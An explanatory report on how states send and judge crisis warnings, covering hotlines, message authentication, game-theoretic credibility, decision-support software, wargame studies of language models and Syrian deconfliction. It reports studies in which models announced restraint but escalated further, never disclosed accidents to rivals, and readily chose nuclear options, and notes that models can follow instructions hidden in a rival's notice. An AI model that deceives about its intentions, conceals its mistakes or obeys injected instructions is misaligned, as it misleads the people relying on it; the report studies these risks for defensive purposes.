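Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects conflicting views on how dangerous the launch was. Peter Pry, a former CIA officer, called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the alert went to Yeltsin's briefcase automatically but reportedly never reached the launch crews. Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed a Russian Defence Ministry institute, saw no danger.

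Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day. He finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day, and rates the danger at 3 out of 10. The newspaper Kommersant had suggested that same week that officials had a motive, because the war in Chechnya had made Russia's army look weak. Podvig also says that Russia's standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on its soil before launching, but SIPRI counts Russia among the states that might launch on warning.

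The sceptics have the better case, because the alarming versions rely heavily on Yeltsin's own account, which he had reasons to dramatise. However, Podvig (2005) points out in *Reducing the risk of accidental launch* that Russia has never officially disclosed the details, so outsiders can't settle whether submarines went on alert. The failed delivery matters more to someone designing a warning, and both sides largely agree about it.

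In January 1999 Norway gave notice of another research rocket. Russian sensors detected it, and a spokesman for the missile forces announced the same day that it was no threat. It is unclear whether the handling of notices had improved or the crews had learned to recognize Norwegian rockets.

### Why China did not take the call in 2023

Hours after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, on the defense ministers' link. Wei declined, and his ministry later said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. Beijing had suspended the link the previous August, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

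Carla Freeman, who directs the Foreign Policy Institute at Johns Hopkins University, and Alison McFarland attribute the silence partly to how China's government works. Information and orders flow down much more easily than up, and officials below the top have little authority to decide anything. An officer who talks to a foreign government on his own initiative also risks being accused of foreign influence. So nobody wants to speak to the Americans until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days.

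Freeman and McFarland also think that China's leaders often prefer silence. In their account, Beijing believes that a reliable hotline would encourage the United States to operate close to China, much as a seatbelt might encourage a driver to speed. Chinese strategists also write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, which China might lose by explaining itself early. Letting junior officers accept messages would help if the problem is organisational, but it would do little if the leaders want the other side to worry.

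David Sedney, who negotiated the 2008 link for the Pentagon, saw test calls and holiday greetings get through. When the Americans raised anything sensitive, the staff who answered promised to check with their leaders, and nothing happened. A successful test therefore shows that the equipment works and that someone answers, but it is weak evidence that anyone will act on a warning.

The link did work in the autumn of 2020, when Chinese leaders feared that President Trump might start a fight with China before the election. General Mark Milley, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart and reassured him. Freeman and McFarland suggest that China welcomed the call because its leaders thought American military action might be imminent. They also credit unofficial contacts between experts and retired officers, through which China's worries had reached the Pentagon.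 If they are right, China may be more willing to accept a pre-strike warning than a call about a balloon that the Americans have already shot down, though one success is weak evidence for this.

Christian Ruhl, a researcher on global risks, has proposed a text-only hotline on which an official can acknowledge a message without replying to it. A junior officer in Beijing could then confirm receipt without appearing to negotiate. The officer would still have to pass the notice up to someone with authority before it could be sent to a radar crew.

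### Which lines work now

Washington and Moscow have kept the risk reduction centres running through the war in Ukraine. Their commanders resumed regular contact in February 2026, after talks in Abu Dhabi. The Washington Times (2026) reports that this channel lets General Alexus Grynkewich, who commands US and NATO forces in Europe, and General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, talk to Russia's general staff under General Valery Gerasimov. Either country can now send a written warning about a strike in Europe through the centres and use the commanders' channel for questions.

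NATO's other members have fewer channels to Moscow. Russia suspended NATO's military liaison mission there in 2021. Alexander Grushko, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said in October 2026 that Russia and the alliance still have an emergency channel and use it when necessary (Petrov, 2026, *МИД РФ подтвердил наличие экстренной линии связи между Россией и НАТО*). Britain relies mainly on its Moscow embassy, but its defence minister, Wes Streeting, has said he would much prefer to have military contact as well (London Loves Business, *UK seeks military hotline with Moscow to avert ‘risk of miscalculation’*).

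The United States and China agreed to reopen their military link in November 2023, but UA.News, citing the South China Morning Post, says officers have rarely used it. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the governments agreed to set up a separate channel for AI incidents.

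A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Xinhua's *【双语】国防部：中美两国防务部门就各层级交流对话保持沟通协调* (2026) reports that China's Defence Ministry called it the fourth such meeting. The Pentagon gave no details of any agreement. Alberque and colleagues list eight hotlines that China has set up with other governments since 1998, but the memorandum could usefully add a rule about who must answer and how soon.

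India and Pakistan have a hotline between their directors general of military operations. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told parliament in August 2026 that the two officers still hold talks and the two countries still send notices of missile tests, according to Zee News' *India- Pakistan maintain functional ties through DGMO talks, nuclear data exchange*.

The line also worked on 10 May 2025, though slowly. India's former defence chief, General Anil Chauhan, says Pakistan called at about 9:30 to seek a ceasefire. The Indian director said he was unavailable until about 3 o'clock, and the two officers then settled on 5 o'clock, according to The Tribune's *Decided between two DGMOs*. India delayed deliberately because it wanted to achieve its military aims first and had planned more strikes, according to Hindustan Times' *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'* (2026).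 An officer who expects a ceasefire request may avoid taking calls, which could also delay a warning sent during those hours.

### Forged messages and broken links

B can tell from an encrypted link which building a message came from, but not whether its author had the authority to promise anything. A familiar voice is even weaker evidence. In mid-2025, according to a State Department cable that reporters obtained, someone used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted three foreign ministers over Signal, an ordinary messaging app. In a war, a forger could send B a reassuring notice to cover a real attack, or a threat in A's name, and country C might benefit from either.

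A digital signature lets B check that a written notice came from A and has not been altered. A's officials first give B a public key, ideally in person and long before a crisis. For each notice, A's software computes a short digest of the text and signs it with a private key that A keeps secret. B's software computes the digest again and uses the public key to check the signature. If a forger changes "six kilometres" to "sixteen", the check fails. The signed text also needs a serial number and the time, so that B can tell if someone records a genuine notice and sends it again the next night.

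A signature doesn't help if someone steals the private key, or if a forged order from above has fooled A's duty officer. To verify a telephone call, the person who answers can hang up, call back on a number he already has and ask for a word from a list the two sides exchanged earlier. This takes a minute or two, which A should count in the delay.

Links also break. On 11 September 2001 the military link in the Pentagon was down, so Armitage had to use the State Department's centre. A may even break a link itself if its plan for the depot raid includes jamming B's air-defence network, because the jamming could stop B's general staff from passing the notice to the radar site.

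Text is easier to send over a poor link than speech. The full notice for the depot raid is about 120 words, or about 5,800 bits. A poor long-distance radio link that carries 75 bits a second could deliver it in about 80 seconds. Even heavily compressed speech typically needs a continuous rate of hundreds of bits a second or more. Ruhl also argues that a text-only channel would be easier to protect against wartime damage.

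CATALINK, proposed by the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group in California, would be a hotline linking many states. Each government would have a simple text device built from open-source hardware and software, so that its rivals' engineers could inspect the design for hidden weaknesses. Messages would travel over a mesh network, in which every station can relay for the others, so they could be routed around damaged stations. Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest inviting experts such as CATALINK's to brief the five recognised nuclear powers on upgrading their links. No government appears to have adopted the system. It could help a message get through despite jamming, but it would not help if an official refused to answer, as Wei did when Austin called.

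### A checklist for choosing a channel

For the depot raid, A would do best to send the text through a message centre and then have its operations duty officer ring B's to confirm that it arrived. Other operations may need a different route, depending on these questions:

- **Who has to act on the message?** Radar crews need a message centre or a commanders' line. A question about war aims needs the leaders.
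- **How long does the whole journey take?** A and B should time it in a drill, at night, from the first draft to the radar site, and allow for that delay when setting the lead time.
- **Did anyone answer during the last crisis?** A record of test calls is not enough.
- **Can the first reader forward the notice without permission?** If not, A should expect hours or days, and agree on a standing rule before it needs one.
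- **Will B confirm that the radar site has the notice?** An acknowledgement from B's Foreign Ministry doesn't count.
- **How will B know that the notice is genuine?** The two sides need to exchange keys and code words in peacetime.
- **Who else will read it?** An intermediary or an ally may warn the target.
- **What is the spare route?** It should not share a building or a cable with the first one, and A's own jamming plan must leave both alone.

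## How the receiving side judges a warning

At 20:56 the shift leader at B's radar site has A's notice, which promises that the drone raid will be limited and stay clear of the radar. A could send the same notice if it planned to blind the radar and then fire missiles through the gap.

### When words alone are worth something

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender loses nothing by sending it and nobody can enforce it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed mathematically in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still inform a listener if the two sides' interests partly overlap. The further apart those interests are, the vaguer a believable message has to be, and if they are far enough apart, the message carries no information.

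A and B have opposing interests in the depot, so B should treat any hint about the target as possible misdirection. If A plans only a raid, both governments want to keep B's crews from mistaking it for a nuclear attack, so B has some reason to believe the line about the radar. A would not share that interest if it planned to destroy B's nuclear forces. The notice would read the same in either case, so B's belief has to depend partly on how likely it thought an attack on its nuclear forces was before the notice came.

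The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that states can't settle disputes just by telling each other what they would do, because each has reasons to lie. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), he described two ways to make a message believable by making it costly. Leaders can tie their hands, for example with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, or sink costs by paying for something up front, such as moving troops. The strategist Thomas Schelling had argued in the 1960s, in Payne's summary, that credibility depends on communicating resolve and limiting one's own future options.

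Schelling and Fearon wrote mostly about threats, where the liar is a state that would back down. A state that lies in a reassurance is planning more than it admits, so a reassurance is convincing only if giving it would hurt a state with such plans. An honest A would lose something if B emptied the depot, but accepting that risk proves little, because an attacker that wanted the radar wouldn't care about the depot. Pulling A's bombers back from forward bases, where B's satellites could see the empty runways, would be stronger evidence. A could also tie its hands by sending the promise about the radar to several neutral governments, which would remember if A broke it.

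A's warning can include a promise that B can check, such as keeping A's drones away from a radar. An honest A gives up little by keeping this promise, while an attacker can't keep it and also hit the radar with those drones. But B finds out late whether A was honest, because a deceiver can keep the promise until the last two minutes, or keep the drones away and destroy the radar with a missile.

### How far a notice should move B's estimate

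Suppose B's officers think there is a 2% chance that a large attack has begun and a 98% chance that they face a limited raid. A state carrying out a limited raid sends a reassuring warning 80% of the time. A state starting a large attack sends the same warning only 40% of the time, because it usually prefers surprise. These figures are invented.

Out of 10,000 such nights, 200 have a large attack, and 80 of those come with a false notice. The other 9,800 have a limited raid, and 7,840 of those come with an honest notice. B therefore receives 7,920 notices, of which 80 are false, so a notice lowers its estimate of the chance of a large attack from 2% to about 1%. In general, B multiplies the odds of a large attack by the share of large attacks that come with a notice, divided by the share of limited raids that do. Here that ratio is 40% to 80%, or one half.

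B's estimate of the chance of a large attack also rises when it receives no notice. This happens on 2,080 of the 10,000 nights, and a large attack comes on 120 of those, so the estimate becomes 5.8%. If B were to raise the alert level of its missile forces whenever its estimate reached 5%, a missing notice would be enough to make it do so.

| How often deceivers warn | Estimate after a notice | Estimate after silence | Estimate after a notice, starting from 30% |
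|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.0% | 5.8% | 18% |
| 60% | 1.5% | 3.9% | 24% |
| 75% | 1.9% | 2.5% | 29% |
| 80%, as often as honest senders | 2.0% | 2.0% | 30% |

The notice is worthless in the bottom row, whatever its tone. The last column applies to a crew that was already alarmed, perhaps by a jammed satellite, before it read the notice. In the top row of that column, the notice still nearly halves the odds of a large attack, but an 18% chance would not reassure anyone.

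B can learn more by watching whether the raid matches the notice. Suppose limited raids go as announced 90% of the time, and raids that cover a larger attack do so 30% of the time. If the drones do what the notice said, B's estimate of the chance of a larger attack falls from 1% to 0.3%. If they don't, it rises to 6.7%, which is higher than if A had sent no notice. A should therefore promise only what its software will reliably do.

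The 40% in the example would change over time. If B relaxed whenever a notice arrived, future attackers would learn to send one, and the figures in the top row would move towards those in the bottom row. B can slow this by making a false notice much less useful to an attacker. It can treat a notice as a reason not to raise the alarm over the announced drones, but never as a reason to watch less closely for missiles.

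### Ten true notices and one lie

Suppose B thinks A's government is equally likely to be reliable, sending notices that are true 99% of the time, or opportunistic, sending notices that are true 80% of the time. After ten true notices, B is 89% confident that A is reliable. One false notice then cuts that to 30%, below where B began, and A would need about fourteen more true notices to get back to 89%. A false notice changes B's confidence much more than a true one because a reliable government would almost never send a false notice, whereas both kinds of government send true ones most of the time.

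In *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005), the political scientist Anne Sartori argued that this gives states a reason to be honest even when nobody can punish them, because a government caught bluffing will find it harder to communicate in its next dispute. But the reasoning fails if an opportunist lies only when the stakes are high. Its notices of small operations would then be as accurate as an honest state's, and a hundred of them would leave B at even odds. B should keep separate records for small and large operations, and admit that the record for large ones is probably empty.

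### When software reads the notice

B's software may combine radar tracks, satellite images and intercepted messages into one picture and draft options for the duty officer. That picture includes A's notice only if somebody has built a way to enter it. Press descriptions of the data fed into Maven, the American targeting software, don't mention notices from rivals. No nuclear-armed state seems to have published how its warning software treats such notices.

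If the notice stays outside the software, the officer has a text describing a limited raid and a screen showing an attack on a strategic radar. If the software accepts the notice as fact, A can switch off B's alarm just by sending a notice. A better design would store the notice as a claim, work out what the sensors should show if the claim were true, and report any difference from the actual readings.

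Language models create another risk because they sometimes follow instructions hidden in their input, and a hostile sender could hide instructions in a notice. B can reduce this risk by giving the software only the fixed fields, such as times and coordinates, and having a person read the rest.

The options that decision-support software shows an officer can also affect the response to a warning. SIPRI warns that opaque recommendations from such software can bias a decision-maker towards acting. If every option on the screen is a military response, the officer has to think unaided of telephoning A and waiting one minute.

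According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. These pledges cover the launch but don't settle who may overrule software that has labelled a raid as harmless or as an attack on the radar.

Past cases give no simple rule for when people should overrule a machine. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles at its highest confidence level, as the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* recounts. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The satellites had picked up sunlight on clouds. But in 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin,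 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

Patriot air-defence missile crews made the opposite mistake in two accidents in 2003, which killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) blames the accidents partly on an error in an automated aid and partly on a habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings. B's duty officer therefore needs authority to disagree with the software in either direction, and headquarters should see both the officer's judgement and the software's.

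### Language models as opponents and advisers

Researchers have mostly tested language models as players in a crisis, which is a different task from judging a rival's warning. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play groups of eight invented countries in a 14-day simulation that began in calm, with an invasion, or with a cyberattack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the countries chose among 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a conflict. Every model escalated at first, and the researchers found no predictable pattern. Fujimoto and Benz report in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions.

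Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a game about a US-Chinese crisis. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the humans and couldn't represent meaningful differences between opponents. The second weakness would matter more to B, because software that treats all senders alike can't identify which ones keep their promises.

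Those models are several generations old, and newer ones handle opponents better. In Payne's 21 games, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash announced an intention each turn and separately chose an action. They could see how an opponent's last five announcements compared with its actions. They used this record, but it often misled them.

Claude's announcements were honest only at low stakes. It went further than announced 70% of the time in the middle range of the escalation scale, which includes the first use of nuclear weapons, and 60% of the time above that range. Its opponents had evidence of this but still rated its recent announcements highly credible 51% of the time, almost the same rate as for GPT-5.2, which seldom went further than it announced.

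Gemini made the reverse error in both games that ended in an accidental all-out strike by GPT-5.2. Just before each strike, Gemini predicted restraint, citing GPT-5.2's habit of announcing more than it did. In one game, it did so despite having noted that "crying wolf" might hide a real strike. Software that discounts a sender's warnings after several empty ones could miss a real one in the same way.

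Trust didn't make the games safer either. When Claude played itself, both sides had high credibility, yet they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and the game was over by the seventh. GPT-5.2 was equally credible when it played itself, but that game lasted a full 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each result comes from a single game, but together they suggest that being believed helps only if the sender is truthfully announcing restraint.

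The receiving side should be especially wary of software that explains away mistakes or fails to explain them. In 21 games played by AI models, accidents occurred in 18. The program prompted the affected player to consider telling its rival about the accident, but no model did. The rivals took the accidents as deliberate.

Payne's design limits how far these results apply to warnings. A player saw its rival's announcement only on the next turn, together with what the rival had done, so no announcement worked as advance notice. Payne also programmed dramatic betrayals to stay in memory longer than other events, so the games can't show whether a model would give one lie that much weight unprompted.

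In another set of games, reported in *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), 15 models played 54 matches on a small board where each player could see only part of the map. Players could write freely to each other every turn and offer a ceasefire or peace. They exchanged many messages, but only one match ended in an agreed peace, and nuclear launches decided 85% of the matches. The rules gave players little reason to make peace, since a win scored three points and peace only one, and Ricci calls the pattern of launches largely mechanical. The more useful result for B may be that about 58% of the models' illegal moves came from a mistaken picture of the board, because software can't check a notice properly if it is wrong about where the drones are.

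Jensen and colleagues studied the advice of eight models by giving them 151 crisis and arms-control scenarios in thousands of variations. They asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. On the escalation questions, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear choice in others. The models picked a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States in otherwise identical situations, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. An officer who asks such a model once learns little about what it would recommend if asked again.

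The answer options in that study did not include sending the rival a private message or requesting more information, the two things B's officer most needs to consider. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all topics, many of the alternatives the models proposed combined the listed options or attached conditions to them.

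The language a model works in can also affect its advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Jensen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in a board game whose rules always made launching the best move. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. B should therefore test its software in the language in which it will read A's notices.

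None of these experiments can show what a government would do. Each model played or advised a whole state, with no ministries to consult, no rival factions and no lives at stake. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report on a NATO wargame set in the Arctic, concludes that realistic AI adversaries would need leadership dynamics, institutional constraints and strategic culture. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers to compare with the models' answers.

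A better experiment would use people. In early 2023, CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* project ran randomised crisis games that varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI. The players had at least ten years of national security experience. Giving such players honest or false notices at random would be much closer to the problem B faces.

### Whether officers trust the machine too much

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025. In each of ten rounds, a cadet had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, a human analyst or an algorithm then gave an opinion, which could be wrong, and the cadet could change their answer.

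In the easier rounds, where the cadets could see enough to check the algorithm's advice, they switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9% of the time. A comparison group of university-educated young people from nine countries did so 9% of the time. Those figures include rounds with good advice as well as rounds with bad advice. For rounds with bad advice alone, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the comparison group.

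They also report that cadets failed to follow correct advice in 44.4% of trials, but this probably doesn't mean the cadets distrusted the machine. The figure is based on 516 trials, close to the 524 expected if the count included every easier round with algorithmic advice, so many of the cadets who didn't follow the advice may already have had the right answer. The researchers concede that they can't separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

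The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, but whether the adviser was human made little difference. This is sensible, and it suggests that B should tell its officers how often the software has been wrong in drills. Knowing a little about AI may be worse than knowing nothing about it. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey of 9,000 adults, those with the least experience of AI slightly distrusted it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most.

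The study shows that over-reliance isn't inevitable, but its participants were cadets identifying pictures for course credit. It doesn't show how tired officers would behave at night when deciding whether a nuclear war has begun.

### What software can check faster than staff

The best argument for using AI at B's centre is that comparing a notice with radar tracks is tedious work that must be done precisely and quickly. Software can draw the announced area on the map, count the aircraft and check every track against the time window several times a second, which a few officers watching forty drones can't do.

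The extra speed matters near the radar. A crew waiting for a drone to cross the six-kilometre line would have two minutes left. Software that projects each drone's heading could prompt the question a minute sooner, when a drone turns from the depot towards the radar. Drones turn sharply when they attack, so this would cause some false alarms. B might therefore require a steady heading for ten seconds first.

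Before the drones arrive, software could also find A's earlier notices and compare each one with the recorded tracks, so that B judges A's honesty by its record rather than by whichever incident the officers remember best.

Comparing the notice with sensor tracks can't show what A intends. If the raid is a cover, the forty drones may fly exactly as announced while A prepares its missiles elsewhere. A perfect match therefore shows only that A described this raid accurately. A could also fool the sensors, since SIPRI notes that an adversary can trick machine-learning systems into critical errors. For example, A could use decoys to make the tracks fit the notice.

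RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, argues that stability may depend on whether understanding keeps pace with warning. It adds that faster warning may help but may also leave less time for interpretation and consultation. The extra minute that the software gives B's radar officers helps only if they use it to call A, and it is lost if their commanders demand a decision a minute sooner.

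### Steps for the receiving centre

1. Check that the notice is genuine and acknowledge it at once. An acknowledgement confirms receipt and accepts nothing.
2. Before discussing the notice, write down how likely a large attack seems. Do it again afterwards, so that everyone can see how much weight the words received.
3. Send the notice to the radar site, the air-defence crews and the general staff together, marked as A's unverified claim.
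4. List what the sensors should show if A is honest, and what they might show if the raid is a cover, such as jammed satellites or missile units leaving their bases.
5. Ask A for something that would hamper a larger attack, such as a wider circle around the radar.
6. Keep every missile-warning crew at normal readiness or higher, whatever the notice promises.
7. Let the software compare the tracks with the fixed fields, while one officer checks the raw radar picture and another argues that the notice is a deception.
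8. If something doesn't match, ring A's operations officer and allow one minute for an answer. Agree on that limit beforehand.
9. If the duty officer and the software disagree, send both assessments up, with the reasons for each.
10. The next day, record whether A kept its word and how large the operation was.

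## Keeping autonomous vehicles and other forces apart in a shared area

Suppose a ceasefire follows the depot raid, and A and B keep flying drones and sailing patrol boats along the same stretch of coast. Neither side is planning an attack, so neither has a strike to warn the other about. But their drones and boats pass within a few kilometres of each other every day, and the two sides have to keep them apart. American and Russian officers kept their forces apart in Syria for years, mostly by telephone.

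### The telephone line over Syria

Russia sent its forces into Syria in September 2015, when a US-led coalition was already bombing Islamic State there. In October the US and Russian defence ministries signed a memorandum on flight safety. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Statement from Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook on Memorandum of Understanding*, the memorandum required professional airmanship, set radio frequencies for aircrews and created a communication line on the ground. It did not provide for sharing intelligence or targets. VOA reported that the Pentagon kept the full text secret at Russia's request and would not reveal the "safe distance" between aircraft, though American crews knew the figure.

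The US-Russian hotline connected the American air command centre in Qatar to Russia's Khmeimim air base in Syria (Turnham, 2018, *What is the US-Russian hotline being used as possible Syria strike looms?*). Normally a colonel at each end did the talking. Two native Russian speakers handled the American side, and by August 2017 there were 10 to 12 calls a day, according to VOA's *As Syria War Tightens, US-Russian Military Hotlines Hum*. That October, The Washington Times (2017) put the figure at 15 to 20.

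The best-documented case of the hotline stopping an attack occurred near Deir ez-Zor on 17 September 2016. Coalition aircraft bombed troops they took for Islamic State fighters, but the troops were probably on the Syrian government's side. The Americans had given the Russians a location that was wrong by several kilometres, according to CNN (2016). When the bombs fell, Russian officers rang the hotline and asked for their usual contact, who was away. Another American offered to take a message, but the Russians hung up, then rang again and waited on hold.

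U.S. Central Command's *U.S Air Forces Central Command completes Dayr Az Zawr investigation* (2016) found that the coalition stopped striking as soon as it received the message, 27 minutes after the first call. In those minutes its aircraft carried out 15 of the day's 32 strikes. If the first caller had given the message to whoever answered, there might have been about half as many strikes. At the pace of the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, 27 minutes would be enough to hit about 19 targets.

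### Russia suspended the arrangement and kept calling

After the American strike on Shayrat air base in April 2017, Russia announced that it was suspending its memorandum with the United States on air safety over Syria. A week later, its deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said that the two sides were still exchanging information but that Moscow was not announcing a resumption, according to TASS's *Russia-US memorandum on air safety over Syria officially not resumed* (2017). By May, calls between the two sides had increased and generals had joined a few of them, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian told Military Times (2017). When a Russian fighter approached an American tanker aircraft unprofessionally, the Americans complained and the Russians apologised.

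In June an American fighter shot down a Syrian Su-22 that was preparing to attack US-backed forces. Two Russian fighters were watching from above, with an American F-22 above them. Daily Maverick (2017) reported that Russia declared an end to cooperation under the memorandum and said it would track coalition planes and drones west of the Euphrates as targets. The Americans continued to fly there while the two sides kept talking.

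Russia could protest in public without giving up the deconfliction calls, which also protected its own pilots. An officer whose rival says it is suspending the calls should therefore keep calling. But neither Russia nor the United States wanted to fight the other over Syria, and a rival that wanted a fight might stop answering.

### A boundary on the ground

Ground forces were harder to keep apart than aircraft because both sides could track aircraft well by radar, but nobody knew where all the militias were. In 2017 the Russian commander, Colonel General Vladimir Zarudnitsky, telephoned at night to demand that American troops leave their base at al-Tanf within 48 hours. A young airman in Qatar interpreted the call. Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who commanded the coalition, asked whether the Russians wanted to talk or fight, and Zarudnitsky said he preferred to talk.

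Townsend then set up his own cell for ground forces, with four interpreters and a Russian-speaking colonel, Robert Hamilton, who describes the work in the Stanley Center's *The Weirdest War* (2022). With an interpreter in the room, Townsend could mute the telephone and ask what the Russians really meant. The main boundary was the Euphrates, with Russian forces to the west and American forces to the east, except in two areas. Townsend ignored a Russian request for an exclusive zone on the eastern bank, 130 kilometres wide and 30 deep.

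The Russians then began firing artillery and missiles into the ground just ahead of US-backed Syrian fighters. They called or emailed first to say they believed Islamic State was there. The Americans replied that their own side was there, but most of the strikes went ahead. Russia used these notifications to push the other side back.

In September 2017 the two sides met in Amman to draw a new line. Russian and Syrian forces had crossed the river the night before so that the line would have to leave them a foothold on the eastern bank. At a second meeting, the delegations extended the line to the Iraqi border and agreed that aircraft could cross it with prior notice. Hamilton writes that neither capital had approved the agreement by the time he left, but that both forces generally respected it.

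The deconfliction line did not prevent a battle in February 2018. The Americans saw fighters gathering near a position they shared with their Syrian partners, and reminded the Russians who was there. A week later, several hundred men attacked. According to U.S. Central Command's *Department Of Defense Press Briefing by Lieutenant General Harrigian* (2018), the coalition called the Russians again before approving air strikes that lasted more than three hours. The coalition estimated that it had killed about 100 attackers, while Hamilton writes that hundreds died and identifies them as Syrian troops and members of Russia's Wagner Group. Russia's military disavowed the attack and did not respond to the strikes. The calls may have made it easier for Russia to stay out, because its commanders knew what the Americans were defending, but it might have stayed out anyway.

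*Northeast Syria Patrol Routes Map* (Dunford, 2020) records that American and Russian patrols also kept blocking each other in north-eastern Syria in 2020. Nobody can count the collisions that the calls prevented. On this evidence, the line worked well for correcting mistakes that neither side wanted, but much less well when one side meant to cause trouble.

### Older rules for ships, aircraft and troops

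The Syrian arrangement resembled rules that the two navies had followed since the 1970s. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped each other and their aircraft made threatening passes. Washington proposed talks in 1968, and in May 1972 the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

The agreement forbids simulated attacks on the other side's ships, launching objects towards them, shining lights on their bridges and performing aerobatics above them, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. Ships manoeuvring close together must use accepted international signals. Each side generally gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft. Naval attachés pass on reports of incidents, and the two navies meet every year to review them. They met in Moscow as late as July 2018, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement*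 (2018).

In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, but Soviet warships still deliberately pushed against American ones in the 1980s. According to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, the agreement also has no rules for encounters between submarines, because the United States insisted on leaving them out. Underwater drones that follow missile submarines would therefore operate without such rules.

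A second agreement, signed in June 1989, also covers forces on land. The United Nations' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990) commits the two governments to preventing four things when their forces are close together in peacetime: straying into the other's territory, harmful use of lasers, dangerous interference with command networks, and hampering the other's forces in a "Special Caution Area" that both have designated. A unit that suspects jamming may tell the other side, which must stop quickly if it finds it is the cause. The text also lists radio frequencies and set phrases for crews who share no language.

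The United States and China have a looser set of rules. A 1998 agreement provides for consultations on maritime safety, and a 2014 memorandum covers encounters between their ships and aircraft. The memorandum relies on the ordinary collision regulations and on the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which Pacific navies developed together. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, says that Chinese warships have nonetheless risked collisions several times. It says calls might not help, partly because China treats military contact as a reward for good behaviour and so reduces it when relations are bad.

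| Arrangement | Where it applies | Who communicates | How it treats uncrewed vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet, 1972 | On and over the high seas | Ships and aircraft by signal; attachés afterwards | Defines aircraft as manned |
| US-Soviet, 1989 | Wherever the two forces are close in peacetime | Individual commanders by radio | Covers any military aircraft, but assumes each has a commander |
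| US-Russian, 2015 | Air over Syria | Aircrews by radio; operations centres by telephone | Text not public |
| US-Chinese, 2014 | Encounters at sea and in the air | Ships and aircraft directly | The code it cites mentions uncrewed aircraft; uncrewed ships need new rules |

### What changes when nobody is aboard

On 14 March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and hit it, and the drone went down in international waters. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* argues that the Russian pilot would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the drone had carried a crew. The 1989 Dangerous Military Activities Agreement covers uncrewed aircraft, but it forbids hampering them only in a Special Caution Area. That ban would have applied only if the two governments had designated that part of the Black Sea as such an area.

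The older rules also depend on somebody answering the radio. The 1989 text defines a commander as "the individual with authority to command or lead" a ship, aircraft or ground unit. An MQ-9 has such a person at a ground station, perhaps thousands of kilometres away, who can talk to a nearby pilot if the drone relays the call. When a drone has lost its link and is flying on its own, nobody can answer the radio for it. The practical substitute is a telephone number for an operations centre whose staff know the drone's last position and what it does when it loses contact. A could also program the drone to broadcast a recorded message on the emergency frequency.

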